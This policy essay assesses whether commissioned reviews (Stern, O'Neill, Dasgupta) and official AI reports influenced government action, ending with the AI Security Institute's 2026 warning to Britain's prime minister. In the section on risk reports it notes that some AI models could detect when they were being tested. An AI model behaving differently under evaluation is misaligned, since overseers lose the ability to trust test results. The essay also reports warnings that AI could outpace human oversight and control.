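A surprising messenger could have a larger or smaller effect on elites than on voters. A permanent secretary knows the Treasury's habits much better than a voter does, so should be more surprised when it departs from them. But they also know who wrote the terms of reference and what the prime minister wanted to hear, which could make the conclusion less surprising. Even a persuaded minister must then decide whether acting is worth a political fight, a decision that people answering an online survey don't face.

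British polls hardly moved after Stern's review, so the weak results for the public matter less for his reputation than they might seem to. But they do limit how far the review could protect politicians from criticism. If voters don't defer to economists, a minister could use it to answer a newspaper editor, a business lobby or the opposition front bench, but not a driver complaining about the price of petrol. So the review gave politicians enough protection to vote for a 2050 target, but was little help if they wanted to raise fuel duty.

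## Two later British reviews built on the same pattern

Since the Stern review, British ministers have twice asked an eminent economist to review a large, slow-moving danger. In 2014 David Cameron, by then prime minister, chose Jim O'Neill to study drug-resistant infections. In 2019 the Treasury chose Partha Dasgupta to study the loss of biodiversity, the variety of living things. The format also spread to Australia, where politicians commissioned a climate review from the economist Ross Garnaut in 2007. Both British reviews won praise and influenced some policies. But neither changed party politics as many people believe Stern's did, so an eminent economist with official backing is evidently not enough to do that.

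### O'Neill on drug-resistant infections

Bacteria that survive an antibiotic pass on their resistance, so antibiotics gradually stop working. By 2014 no new class of antibiotics had reached the market in more than 25 years, according to *Prime Minister warns of global threat of antibiotic resistance*, Downing Street's announcement of the review.

Cameron took up antimicrobial resistance largely because Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer, had pressed it on the government. She had called it a "ticking time bomb" that should rank with terrorism, as BBC News' *Antibiotic resistance* recalled. (David King had compared climate change with terrorism ten years earlier.) Clift (2019), in *Review of Progress on Antimicrobial Resistance*, credits her persistence with reviving ministers' concern. Britain had adopted a five-year strategy on resistance in 2013 and helped draft the resolution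 that led to a World Health Organization (WHO) action plan in 2015. As with climate change, scientific advisers had shaped much of the policy before an economist became involved.

Jeremy Farrar ran the Wellcome Trust, the medical charity that hosted the review and paid for much of it. He said an economist was chosen because resistance was an economic and social challenge as well as a scientific one. Ministers also wanted someone well known in the emerging economies. O'Neill had been head of economic research at the bank Goldman Sachs, where he coined the term "BRIC" for Brazil, Russia, India and China. Downing Street did not mention Stern, although scientists at a Royal Society meeting that May or June had asked for a response like the one to climate change.

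O'Neill knew little about medicine, and joked to Davies that the experts seemed to know so much that he couldn't see why they needed him. He became a Treasury minister in May 2015 and still held that post when he published his final report a year later, according to *UK leads the global antibiotics revolution*. By then he was closer to the government than Stern had been, though his review was never a Treasury review.

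In December 2014, his team published its headline figures, which projected that if governments did nothing, resistant infections would kill 10 million people a year by 2050 and cost the world economy a cumulative $100 trillion. *Current accounts of antimicrobial resistance* describes earlier forecasts of the economic cost as relatively small and explains that the later ones rest on different assumptions. In 2012, for example, the health economists Richard Smith and Jo Coast argued that estimates should cover the possible loss of modern healthcare, such as hip replacements that would be too risky without antibiotics. The estimates depended on which costs were counted, as they had with Stern's 5% and 20%.

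Other researchers disputed the projection of 10 million deaths, and a 2024 forecast in *The Lancet* put deaths directly caused by resistance at about 1.9 million a year by 2050. Like Nordhaus's criticism of Stern, the dispute did O'Neill little political harm. According to Clift, the World Bank called his team's work "remarkable", and people kept quoting the figures to justify urgent action.

Doctors should use a good new antibiotic as little as possible, which limits its sales. If a company spends $1 billion developing a drug and doctors save it for 10,000 patients a year at $2,000 each, sales of $20 million a year would take fifty years to cover the development cost, even if the pills cost nothing to make. O'Neill's most expensive proposal was therefore to give "market entry rewards" of around $1 billion to any company that brought a badly needed antibiotic to market, however little doctors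 used it. His whole programme would cost up to $40 billion over ten years, or about 0.005% of world GDP a year, compared with the 1% Stern had asked for.

The Conservatives promised in their 2015 manifesto to take forward O'Neill's recommendations, a year before his final report. Ministers welcomed it in September 2016 in the Department of Health's *Government response to the Review on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016). They were already spending £265 million on the Fleming Fund, which improved laboratories and monitoring in poorer countries, and had committed £50 million to research. They also promised to halve inappropriate prescribing by 2020. They strongly supported market entry rewards, but wanted countries to fund them jointly.

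Ministers also promised to cut antibiotic use in livestock from 62mg per kilogram of animal to 50mg by 2018. The 50mg figure came from O'Neill's review, much as Defra's 2007 carbon price came from Stern's. Farmers met the target two years early, but British poultry producers had already cut their use by 44% between 2012 and 2015, so the industry was reducing antibiotic use without him.

In September 2016, 193 countries signed a United Nations declaration on resistance. The government's announcement, *UK secures historic United Nations Declaration on antimicrobial resistance* (2016), credits a campaign led by Davies and the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt. Clift thinks O'Neill probably made a material contribution too, but finds it difficult to separate his influence from that of the WHO plan. O'Neill had pinned his hopes on the G20, the group of large economies that had the money, but in July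 2017 its leaders promised only to "further examine practical market incentive options".

Clift concluded that there had been very little progress on the review's central and most expensive recommendations. He was writing for Chatham House, a think tank that O'Neill chaired, so his criticism is more convincing than the praise around it. O'Neill agreed in his foreword. He saw some progress in seven of his ten areas, but virtually none on diagnostic tests, vaccines or the market for new drugs, and he blamed a lack of money for all three.

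### Dasgupta on biodiversity

Philip Hammond, the Chancellor, announced the biodiversity review in his Spring Statement of March 2019, three months before he warned about the cost of net zero. He said there was "an economic as well as an environmental case" for protecting nature, according to *A comment on the environmental credentials of the Chancellor's Spring Statement* by the RSPB, a bird conservation charity.

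This time the comparison with Stern came immediately. In Parallel Parliament's *Spring Statement Debate* (2019), the Conservative MP Rebecca Pow told Hammond that the review could do for biodiversity what Stern's had done for climate change. Hammond agreed it could have far-reaching consequences, but he had just told the House that his environmental reviews came with no extra money. Stern welcomed the new review through the Grantham Research Institute (2019), the LSE institute he chairs.

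Officials wrote in the terms of reference, *Independent Review on the Economics of Biodiversity* (2019), that they wanted to reach economic and finance policymakers first. Dasgupta, an emeritus professor at Cambridge, had the standing to reach them. But he had also worked with ecologists for decades and, according to the University of Cambridge, chaired the board of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Given that background, his conclusion that economists were neglecting nature was unsurprising.

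In his 600-page report, published in February 2021, Dasgupta argued chiefly that GDP is the wrong measure of success. If a fishing town doubles its catch, its GDP rises at once, even if the fish cannot breed fast enough to replace themselves and the town is using up the asset it lives on, because GDP includes the catch but not the remaining fish. He wanted governments to track "inclusive wealth", which adds natural assets to machines, buildings, and people's health and skills.

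Dasgupta did not estimate what the loss of biodiversity would cost the world. In his launch speech, which the Royal Society's *The Economics of Biodiversity* reproduces, he said that governments subsidise the use of nature by $4 trillion to $6 trillion a year, or 5% to 7% of world GDP. The report also says that it would take 1.6 Earths to sustain current living standards. A finance minister cannot compare either figure with the cost of a remedy. Dasgupta did not give a total for that cost, although he cited an estimate of $140 billion a year for protecting 30% of the world's land and sea.

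Steele (2021), in *The Dasgupta Review needed to engage today's finance ministers*, thought this a serious mistake. Steele, chief economist of the environmental research institute IIED, contrasted the report with Stern's simple comparison of 5% and 1%. Dasgupta could have used existing estimates, such as one made for the European Union in 2008 that put the loss at 7% of world GDP by 2050. But he had long objected to pricing the whole living world, since nobody would be left to collect the money if it disappeared. His position is reasonable as economics, but it left ministers without a figure to quote. Steele also counted only three references to finance ministries in the report. When someone at the launch asked which single change mattered most, Dasgupta chose how nature is taught in economics.

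The Treasury commissioned *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), but Rishi Sunak, by then Chancellor, did not attend its launch, whereas Brown had sat beside Stern at his. In other respects the Treasury repeated its methods of 2006, down to publishing a long page of praise for the review. On that page, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, compared the review with Stern's, as did officials from the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the Inter-American Development Bank. O'Neill also contributed praise.

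The government replied to Dasgupta's review in June 2021. According to Hansard's *Written Statements* (2021), it committed to a "nature positive" future and to reversing the global loss of biodiversity by 2030. The environment secretary and Kemi Badenoch, then a junior Treasury minister, signed the foreword to the full reply, HM Treasury's *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021). Badenoch later became Conservative leader and promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. The reply overstates Dasgupta's influence by listing a £640 million fund for trees and peatland as a response to his review, though the Treasury had announced the fund in its 2020 budget.

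It also extends "biodiversity net gain", a rule that developers must leave habitats in a better state than they found them, to major infrastructure such as power stations. Hammond had already announced the basic rule on the day he announced the review, as IEMA's *Spring Statement* reported. Green Alliance (2021), an environmental think tank, welcomed some of the reply but found little new investment in it.

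The best evidence for Dasgupta's influence is a legally binding target to halt the decline of species in England by 2030. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a minister told a committee of MPs that the government had adopted the target "in light of Professor Dasgupta's findings". The minister was defending the government's record, and so had a motive to credit the review, and environmental groups had been petitioning for such a target. Still, ministers cited the review to explain a specific clause, and nobody has shown that they did the same with Stern and the Climate Change Act.

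Parliament passed the clause in November 2021 as part of the Environment Act. Ministers had published a draft of the first part of that law in December 2018, before Hammond announced the review. They did so mainly because Britain needed to replace European environmental rules after Brexit.

### The three reviews side by side

| | Stern | O'Neill | Dasgupta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Chancellor, with the prime minister | Prime minister, with the Wellcome Trust | Chancellor |
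| Author's position | Serving head of the Government Economic Service | Former Goldman Sachs economist; Treasury minister from 2015 | Emeritus professor at Cambridge |
| Headline number | Damage equal to 5% to 20% of world GDP a year | 10 million deaths a year by 2050; $100 trillion lost | None for the cost of inaction |
| Cost of remedy | 1% of world GDP a year | Up to $40 billion over ten years | No total |
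| Party competition on the issue | Intense | Very little | Little |
| Organised campaign | Large and public | Mostly doctors, officials and researchers | Large, with many other aims |
| Legislation within three years | Climate Change Act 2008 | No major law | Environment Act 2021, already in preparation |

The Environment Act came nine months after Dasgupta's report, while the Climate Change Act came 25 months after Stern's. The shorter gap is weak evidence that Dasgupta had more influence, because in both cases other people had started on the law before the economist reported.

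O'Neill's case is the strongest evidence against the idea that governments act because an economist tells them to. Governments praised his analysis but did not fund his programme, even though he had a prime minister's support, a frightening and widely quoted number, and a remedy that cost a tiny fraction of Stern's. They could have afforded it, since by 2019 the Global Fund, which they had set up to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, had paid out more than $40 billion, about the cost of O'Neill's whole programme.

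O'Neill's subject, antibiotic resistance, lacked the political pressure that Stern's had. The nearest British equivalent to the Friends of the Earth campaign was Antibiotic Guardian, a government-run scheme that had collected nearly 32,000 online pledges by September 2016. No opposition leader was trying to promise more than Cameron on the subject, as Cameron had once done to Labour on climate change. Biodiversity, which had plenty of campaigners and a bill already before Parliament, got a legal target. Kingdon's model of policy streams would predict this pattern, and the economist's name adds little to the explanation.

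An admirer of Stern could answer that neither later review was a fair test, since O'Neill's had a headline number but no Treasury commission, and Dasgupta's had the reverse. The two cases can't rule out that persuading a government takes both. They do count against the simpler claim that an eminent economist or a finance ministry's name is enough alone.

### Influence without a statute

A fairer objection is that laws are the wrong thing to count. O'Neill wanted buyers to stop paying for antibiotics by the dose, and in 2022 NHS England began paying two companies a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year each, however much of their drugs doctors prescribed. O'Neill also reported that newly announced funding for early-stage research already matched what his review had called for, provided governments and donors sustained it. He admitted that some of this might have happened without him, but doubted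 it.

Dasgupta's influence on finance is harder to establish. The minister's letter mentions extra money for official statistics on natural assets and the inclusion of biodiversity in the rules for green government bonds. In December 2022 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut subsidies that harm nature by at least $500 billion a year by 2030, close to what he had argued for. But they had been discussing such subsidies for more than a decade, and negotiators could draw on many reports besides his.

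Officials, vets, statisticians or health service managers could make most of these changes without asking voters for anything. Stern's numbers also had their clearest effect on a change of this kind, in the rules for appraising projects. An economist's review seems to work best on people who already have the authority to act and need a method or a figure. Even then the gains can be fragile. In July 2025 the government ended its support for the Fleming Fund as part of its cuts to overseas aid.

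### How much three cases can prove

The three reviews differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Timing was one difference. O'Neill published five weeks before the referendum on leaving the European Union, against the advice of someone who warned that Cameron would be too busy to promote the report. Cameron lost the referendum and resigned. Dasgupta published during a pandemic lockdown.

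The problems differ as well. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so Parliament could write a single number into law, but no comparable unit exists for nature. Pitchforth, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Global action on antimicrobial resistance*, point out that governments can only slow resistance, whereas the technology for a carbon-neutral economy already exists. Either difference might explain why climate change got the stronger law, regardless of who wrote the reviews.

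These cases also don't show whether Stern was necessary, since all three had an economist. Testing that requires a policy that succeeded without an economist in the lead, and Pitchforth and colleagues offer the example of tobacco control. They trace it to medical evidence such as the US Surgeon General's 1964 report, and explain that smoking bans became politically attractive partly because of evidence that smoke harms bystanders. Economists contributed later, after doctors had made the case.

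Davies, who had done much to bring about O'Neill's review, was one of Pitchforth's co-authors. Six years after O'Neill reported, they suggested that efforts against antimicrobial resistance might benefit from a body like the IPCC, whose warnings Stern is supposed to have made politicians hear.

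## What official reviews of AI have changed so far

Governments have commissioned reports on AI since the early 1970s. Reports on research funding and economic growth usually led to action, mainly because the people who commissioned them also controlled the money. Reports on risk have changed less, except in California, where one shaped a law. In November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted a warning from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, when he announced a new cabinet committee. But he had several other reasons to act that week.

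No finance ministry commissioned any of the six reports below, and no economist led one.

| Report | Commissioner | Lead author | Main finding | What government did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthill, 1973 | Science Research Council | Applied mathematician | AI had not delivered what researchers promised | Cut most funding |
| Hall and Pesenti, 2017 | Business and culture departments | Computer scientist; head of an AI company | Britain needed more AI skills, data and research | Funded an industry package |
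| Clifford, 2025 | Technology secretary | Technology investor | Britain needed far more computing power | Promised to carry out the whole plan |
| International AI Safety Report, 2024–26 | British government, after an international summit | Computer scientist, with about 100 experts | AI is advancing quickly and the evidence on safeguards is thin | Agreed no common rules |
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | US State Department | Small AI consultancy | Advanced AI could threaten human survival | Passed no such law |
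| California report, 2025 | State governor | Two computer scientists and a former judge | Developers should disclose more and report incidents | Passed SB 53 |

### Lighthill's case for doing less

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked Sir James Lighthill for his view of AI. Lighthill held Newton's old chair of mathematics at Cambridge and was an authority on fluid dynamics, not computing. He spent about two months reading and talking to researchers.

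He saw value in automating industrial tasks and in using computers to model the brain. Researchers hoped that building general-purpose robots would connect the two, but he thought this work had largely failed. One reason was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that weighs 10 options at each step has to examine 100 sequences to look two steps ahead and 10 billion to look ten steps ahead, so methods that solved toy puzzles were useless on real problems.

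The council published the report in 1973, along with replies from researchers, and Lighthill defended it in a televised debate. Most British universities then lost their funding for AI research. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard textbook on AI that the government ended its support at all but two.

Lighthill's review is the best evidence among the six cases that one commissioned author can change policy. The council awarded the grants, so it could act on his advice without persuading anyone else, and stopping grants saves money. However, the historian Jon Agar found in 2020 that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so his verdict was less independent than it looked. American military funders also cut back on AI in the 1970s, partly for their own reasons.

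The cuts lasted about a decade. A Japanese programme to build intelligent computers alarmed ministers, and in 1982 they set up a committee under John Alvey, an engineer at British Telecom. The following year they launched a £350 million programme with industry that funded AI research again.

### Two reviews about growth

Theresa May's government asked Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the AI company BenevolentTech, how to expand Britain's AI industry. They made 18 recommendations in October 2017, including industry-funded master's degrees and a national role for the Alan Turing Institute, a data science centre. Six months later ministers announced a "sector deal" with £603 million of newly allocated money and up to £342 million from existing budgets.

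The review's influence is well documented, because ministers named it in the deal and took up specific proposals from it, such as the master's degrees. But ministers had commissioned it because they already wanted to support the industry, and they would probably have spent money on AI anyway, so Hall and Pesenti mainly influenced how it was spent.

Matt Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* may have had a larger effect. Clifford, an investor in technology start-ups, began work on it in July 2024 for Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government. That August, ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, which they said the Conservatives had announced without funding. In January 2025 Clifford recommended a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI by 2030, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to carry out all 50 recommendations. By June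 ministers had committed £750 million to a supercomputer in Edinburgh, one of the projects they had shelved.

No spending reversal in the record on Stern is as clear as this one. Even so, it doesn't prove that the AI review caused the change, because the University of Edinburgh and Scottish politicians had also been lobbying for the supercomputer.

Clifford's plan did worse where it had organised opponents. He wanted copyright rules that would make it easier for AI companies to train models on published work. Musicians and writers campaigned against the change, and ministers backed away from the version they had first preferred. Brown had similarly avoided green taxes where he expected protests.

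Clifford's later career has also raised doubts about having someone from the industry write a review. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a select committee chair expressed concern about his appointment to a global lobbying role. The appointment came after he had finished the plan, so it is weak evidence of his motives when he wrote it, but critics could now cite the appointment against him.

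### Reports about risk

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent in AI to the IPCC's assessments. Britain commissioned it after hosting a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, as chair. About 100 experts contributed, and about 30 countries nominated advisers. An interim edition came out in May 2024, followed by full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in the autumn of 2025.

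Bengio's panel summarises evidence and deliberately recommends no policies. In its first full report, the panel said that governments that wait for firm evidence of a danger may act too late, while those that act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless. In the second, it reported that some models could detect when they were being tested, which makes test results less reliable, and that several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a weapon.

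Governments did not become more cautious after the first full report. Leaders met in Paris within two weeks, and the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned against excessive regulation. Britain and the United States declined to sign even a mild joint declaration. The United States then withheld its support from the 2026 edition of the report. This timing does not show that Bengio's report made governments less cautious, and it would be equally weak evidence of the report's influence if they had become more cautious.

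The International AI Safety Report's influence is easier to see in the work of other experts. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025), for example, adopted its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Similarly, the IPCC supplied the science for the Stern Review, which made recommendations.

Gladstone AI, an American company that briefed government employees on AI, made far more drastic proposals in a report that the State Department commissioned in late 2022 under a $250,000 contract. Its team, which included two people trained as physicists, interviewed more than 200 people and warned in March 2024 of an "extinction-level threat to the human species". The team wanted Congress to create a new agency and make it illegal to train AI models using more than a certain amount of computing power without permission.

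Congress did neither. The State Department had attached a disclaimer that the report's views were not the government's, and had no power to carry out the main proposals itself. President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about very large training runs, but he signed it in October 2023, before the report came out, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Being officially commissioned evidently brought the Gladstone report press attention but little authority.

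In California, the governor who commissioned a report on AI could also sign bills into law. In September 2024, Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made AI developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. He then asked for advice from the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and from Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. In June 2025 they recommended that developers publish more about safety and report serious incidents, that outsiders test developers' models, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

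State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, had already introduced a narrower one, SB 53. In July he expanded it, crediting the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed it in September. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy has the best-documented influence of any report on AI risk. The legislature referred to it in the text of SB 53, a senator said he had amended the bill because of it, and Governor Newsom cited it when he signed the law. Most of the law's ideas had already appeared in SB 1047, which Newsom had recently vetoed, but the report probably made it easier for him to sign a law on the same subject. The report also supported testing by outsiders, but legislators dropped a requirement for independent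 audits before the final vote.

### The AI Security Institute's warning to Burnham

Unlike all these reviews, AISI is permanent. Rishi Sunak, who founded it as prime minister in 2023, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The institute had been close to ministers for years by the time Burnham took office in July 2026. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became Starmer's AI adviser in August 2025, reporting directly to him and splitting her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

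Ministers had also used the institute's findings before. In 2026, after the institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, ministers wrote an open letter urging company boards to make cybersecurity a priority. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* notes that the letter repeated earlier calls, so the tests added a new reason for existing advice.

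On 29 November the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete (previously Sunak's AI adviser) and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

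The institute had measurements to support the first part of this warning. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found the length of hacking tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it estimated the doubling time at under five months. The tasks would become about 2.8 times as long in a year at the first rate, and more than five times as long at the second.

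The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. He said AI was at a "tipping point" beyond which it could do significant harm. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 countries to agree when Britain hosts their summit in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for the compact: humans stay in control of AI, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and the technology serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

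### How much the letter changed

Burnham plainly made use of the technical body's advice, since he read it aloud and announced a policy the same afternoon. But his government had taken several of the relevant decisions before the letter arrived.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September | Burnham promises to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda |
| Mid-October | Ministers propose new powers over AI companies |
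| 18 November | A committee of MPs calls for AI safety laws |
| 20 November | Ministers, replying to a different committee, stress the role of existing regulators |
| 27 November | Hackers attack the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) |
| 28 November | Burnham speaks to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| **29 November** | **AISI's directors write to Burnham** |
| 30 November | Burnham addresses the Liaison Committee |

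The October powers were in a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes them as very broad powers for the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers had already put another £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI and strengthening cyber defences. The main new elements on 30 November were the cabinet committee, the four principles and Burnham's tone.

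The principles had a precedent too. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, had called for independent checks on companies' safety claims and compulsory reporting of incidents. The committee's members come from three parties, and its chair, Liam Byrne, told Burnham that the principles echoed many of theirs. The resemblance doesn't prove that Burnham's staff took the principles from the MPs, since many people who work on AI policy want the same things.

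Burnham's tone on AI did change. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the *Financial Times* as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him in July. In September the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham responded in the Commons that day that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was still struggling in October to agree how far rules should go.

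In the exchange that Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham said his intervention had come from AISI, other leaders and conversations with the AI companies, where "even they are becoming worried". He also credited Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, with teaching colleagues about AI. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet at all.

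The attack on the DWP three days before the hearing had shown ministers the danger and forced the department to take services offline. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the attack's speed and nature indicated the hackers had used AI. Organisations had also reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the measures he announced responded directly to the attack, including an investigation of the incident and a review of every department's defences. Tom Ough, a journalist quoted by The Week, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised".

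The letter is unlikely to have started the process, because Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the directors wrote it. He also told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" about his statement, and he asked the institute to publish the letter. The directors probably wrote it with the hearing in mind, to set out in public what they had been telling him in private. If so, they still influenced him, but as advisers with regular access, whose influence outsiders can seldom trace to one document.

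In 2004 Downing Street tried to keep David King away from the media when his warnings risked annoying an American president. By contrast, the prime minister wanted the public to hear AISI's warning, even though it also fit poorly with American policy. Trump had dismissed the need for international guardrails in September, according to the Associated Press (2026).

Burnham's response shows that a government can take a warning about AI seriously even when no economist delivers it. But the same letter might have had less effect in a quieter month. The institute's findings, the companies' worries and the cyberattacks all supported the same conclusion, and Burnham had little reason to work out which had persuaded him.

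### Agreement before law

Burnham has not promised an AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants common international principles first and has set no timetable for domestic legislation. He accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the 2027 summit and that the cyber security bill does not cover the whole problem.

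Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* was already criticising ministers in September 2025 for not having published even a consultation. It also cited a YouGov poll in which nearly four in five Britons supported an AI regulator, so fear of voters explains less of this delay than it did for carbon taxes. Ministers may be more worried about driving away investment or starting a dispute with the United States.

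AISI depends on the voluntary cooperation of the companies whose models it tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that this does not guarantee access to a model before its release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ministers replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Byrne told Burnham at the hearing that Anthropic had since redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

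AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, by the Associated Press's figures. In May the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that resembled AISI's approach. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Other governments can adopt them without waiting for the Manchester summit, but a company could still decline to hand over a model unless those governments also pass laws.

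## Whether an economics ministry's review of AI risk could carry similar authority

Nobody appears to have formally proposed a Stern-type review of AI risk. The Treasury has a body of economists studying AI, but ministers set it up to look at jobs, productivity and growth, not catastrophe. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has published the kind of calculation such a review would contain, but without a ministry's backing. Ministers would probably listen to a Treasury review that included such a calculation. But its headline number would depend on much rougher guesses than Stern's did, and AI could change a great deal before the review was published.

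### The AI Economics Institute

As Chancellor, Rachel Reeves launched the AI Economics Institute (AIEI) on 8 June 2026. The Treasury runs it jointly with DSIT, the science and technology department. Officials modelled it on AISI, so it sits inside government but can recruit specialists from outside. Its chair is Simon Johnson, an MIT professor who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Like Stern, he used to be chief economist of an international institution, in his case the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

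The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) tasks the institute with gathering evidence on how AI is affecting the British economy and modelling where it might lead. More than 20 large companies, including BT and EDF, agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a joint statement promising "close collaboration" and insights into how people across the economy use AI. The AI Security Institute remains responsible for testing the companies' models for danger.

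Neither that paper nor the institute's research plan, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), mentions catastrophic risk. One question in the plan is what main risks Britain is exposed to, and the examples given are dependence on computing power, energy, talent and global supply chains. The institute could still study catastrophic risk, because it will work with AISI, the Bank of England and others on scenarios for how AI might develop and affect the economy, and a scenario in which AI causes a disaster would fit that brief. But the institute publishes only "selected analysis", so an awkward result might never come out, and officials stressed that it is "not a policy-setting body". Stern, by contrast, had to report in public, and ministers had asked him about policies.

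Johnson's own concerns are also different. In July he told Wong (2026), in *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem*, that AI would probably replace many people in routine jobs, including white-collar workers early in their careers. In *An interview with Simon Johnson* (Project Syndicate, 2023), he opposed the six-month pause in advanced AI development that many technology leaders wanted, partly because some developers would ignore it and use the time to catch up.

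### What economists agreed to sign

Five weeks after the institute opened, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and three colleagues released a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Johnson signed it too, according to the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that within days nearly 2,000 people had signed, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

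They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more, and far faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of AI immediately and to build institutions that would steer it "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". The only risk they named was large-scale job loss.

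The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to Lichtenberg (2026), and one of the organisers, Anton Korinek, was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. People who already discount the companies' warnings could therefore discount this one too.

Critics mostly attacked the verb "steer". John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, declined to sign because the statement named no policy and he might later be associated with ones he disliked. His Noahpinion post *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* traces the idea of steering to a book by Johnson and Daron Acemoglu, who had helped to revise the statement before signing it. Smith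 thinks steering is close to impossible, because inventors can't tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that AI would replace radiologists, but hospitals then hired more of them.

Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, rewrote the statement instead of signing it. His version, in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026), puts the gains before the harms and replaces "guardrails" with the ability to respond quickly. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* raises the concern that ministers will miss the caveats and hear only that they must do something. Its example is the EU's data protection law of 2016, which was meant to protect consumers but increased market concentration.

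These objections are to managing AI's effect on jobs. Smith wrote in the same article that AI is "a very severe security threat" and that governments must act on it. The row over the statement is therefore weak evidence of how economists would receive a report on catastrophic risk. It does suggest that their agreement is thin, since hundreds of them could endorse four sentences but the argument began at the first word that implied a policy. Stern's review was 700 pages long and had to recommend policies.

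### The nearest things to a proposal

The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, has recommended an official review of how artificial general intelligence might affect jobs, including a white paper on a universal basic income or a negative income tax. Economists would conduct this review, but it would not cover the danger that AI might kill people.

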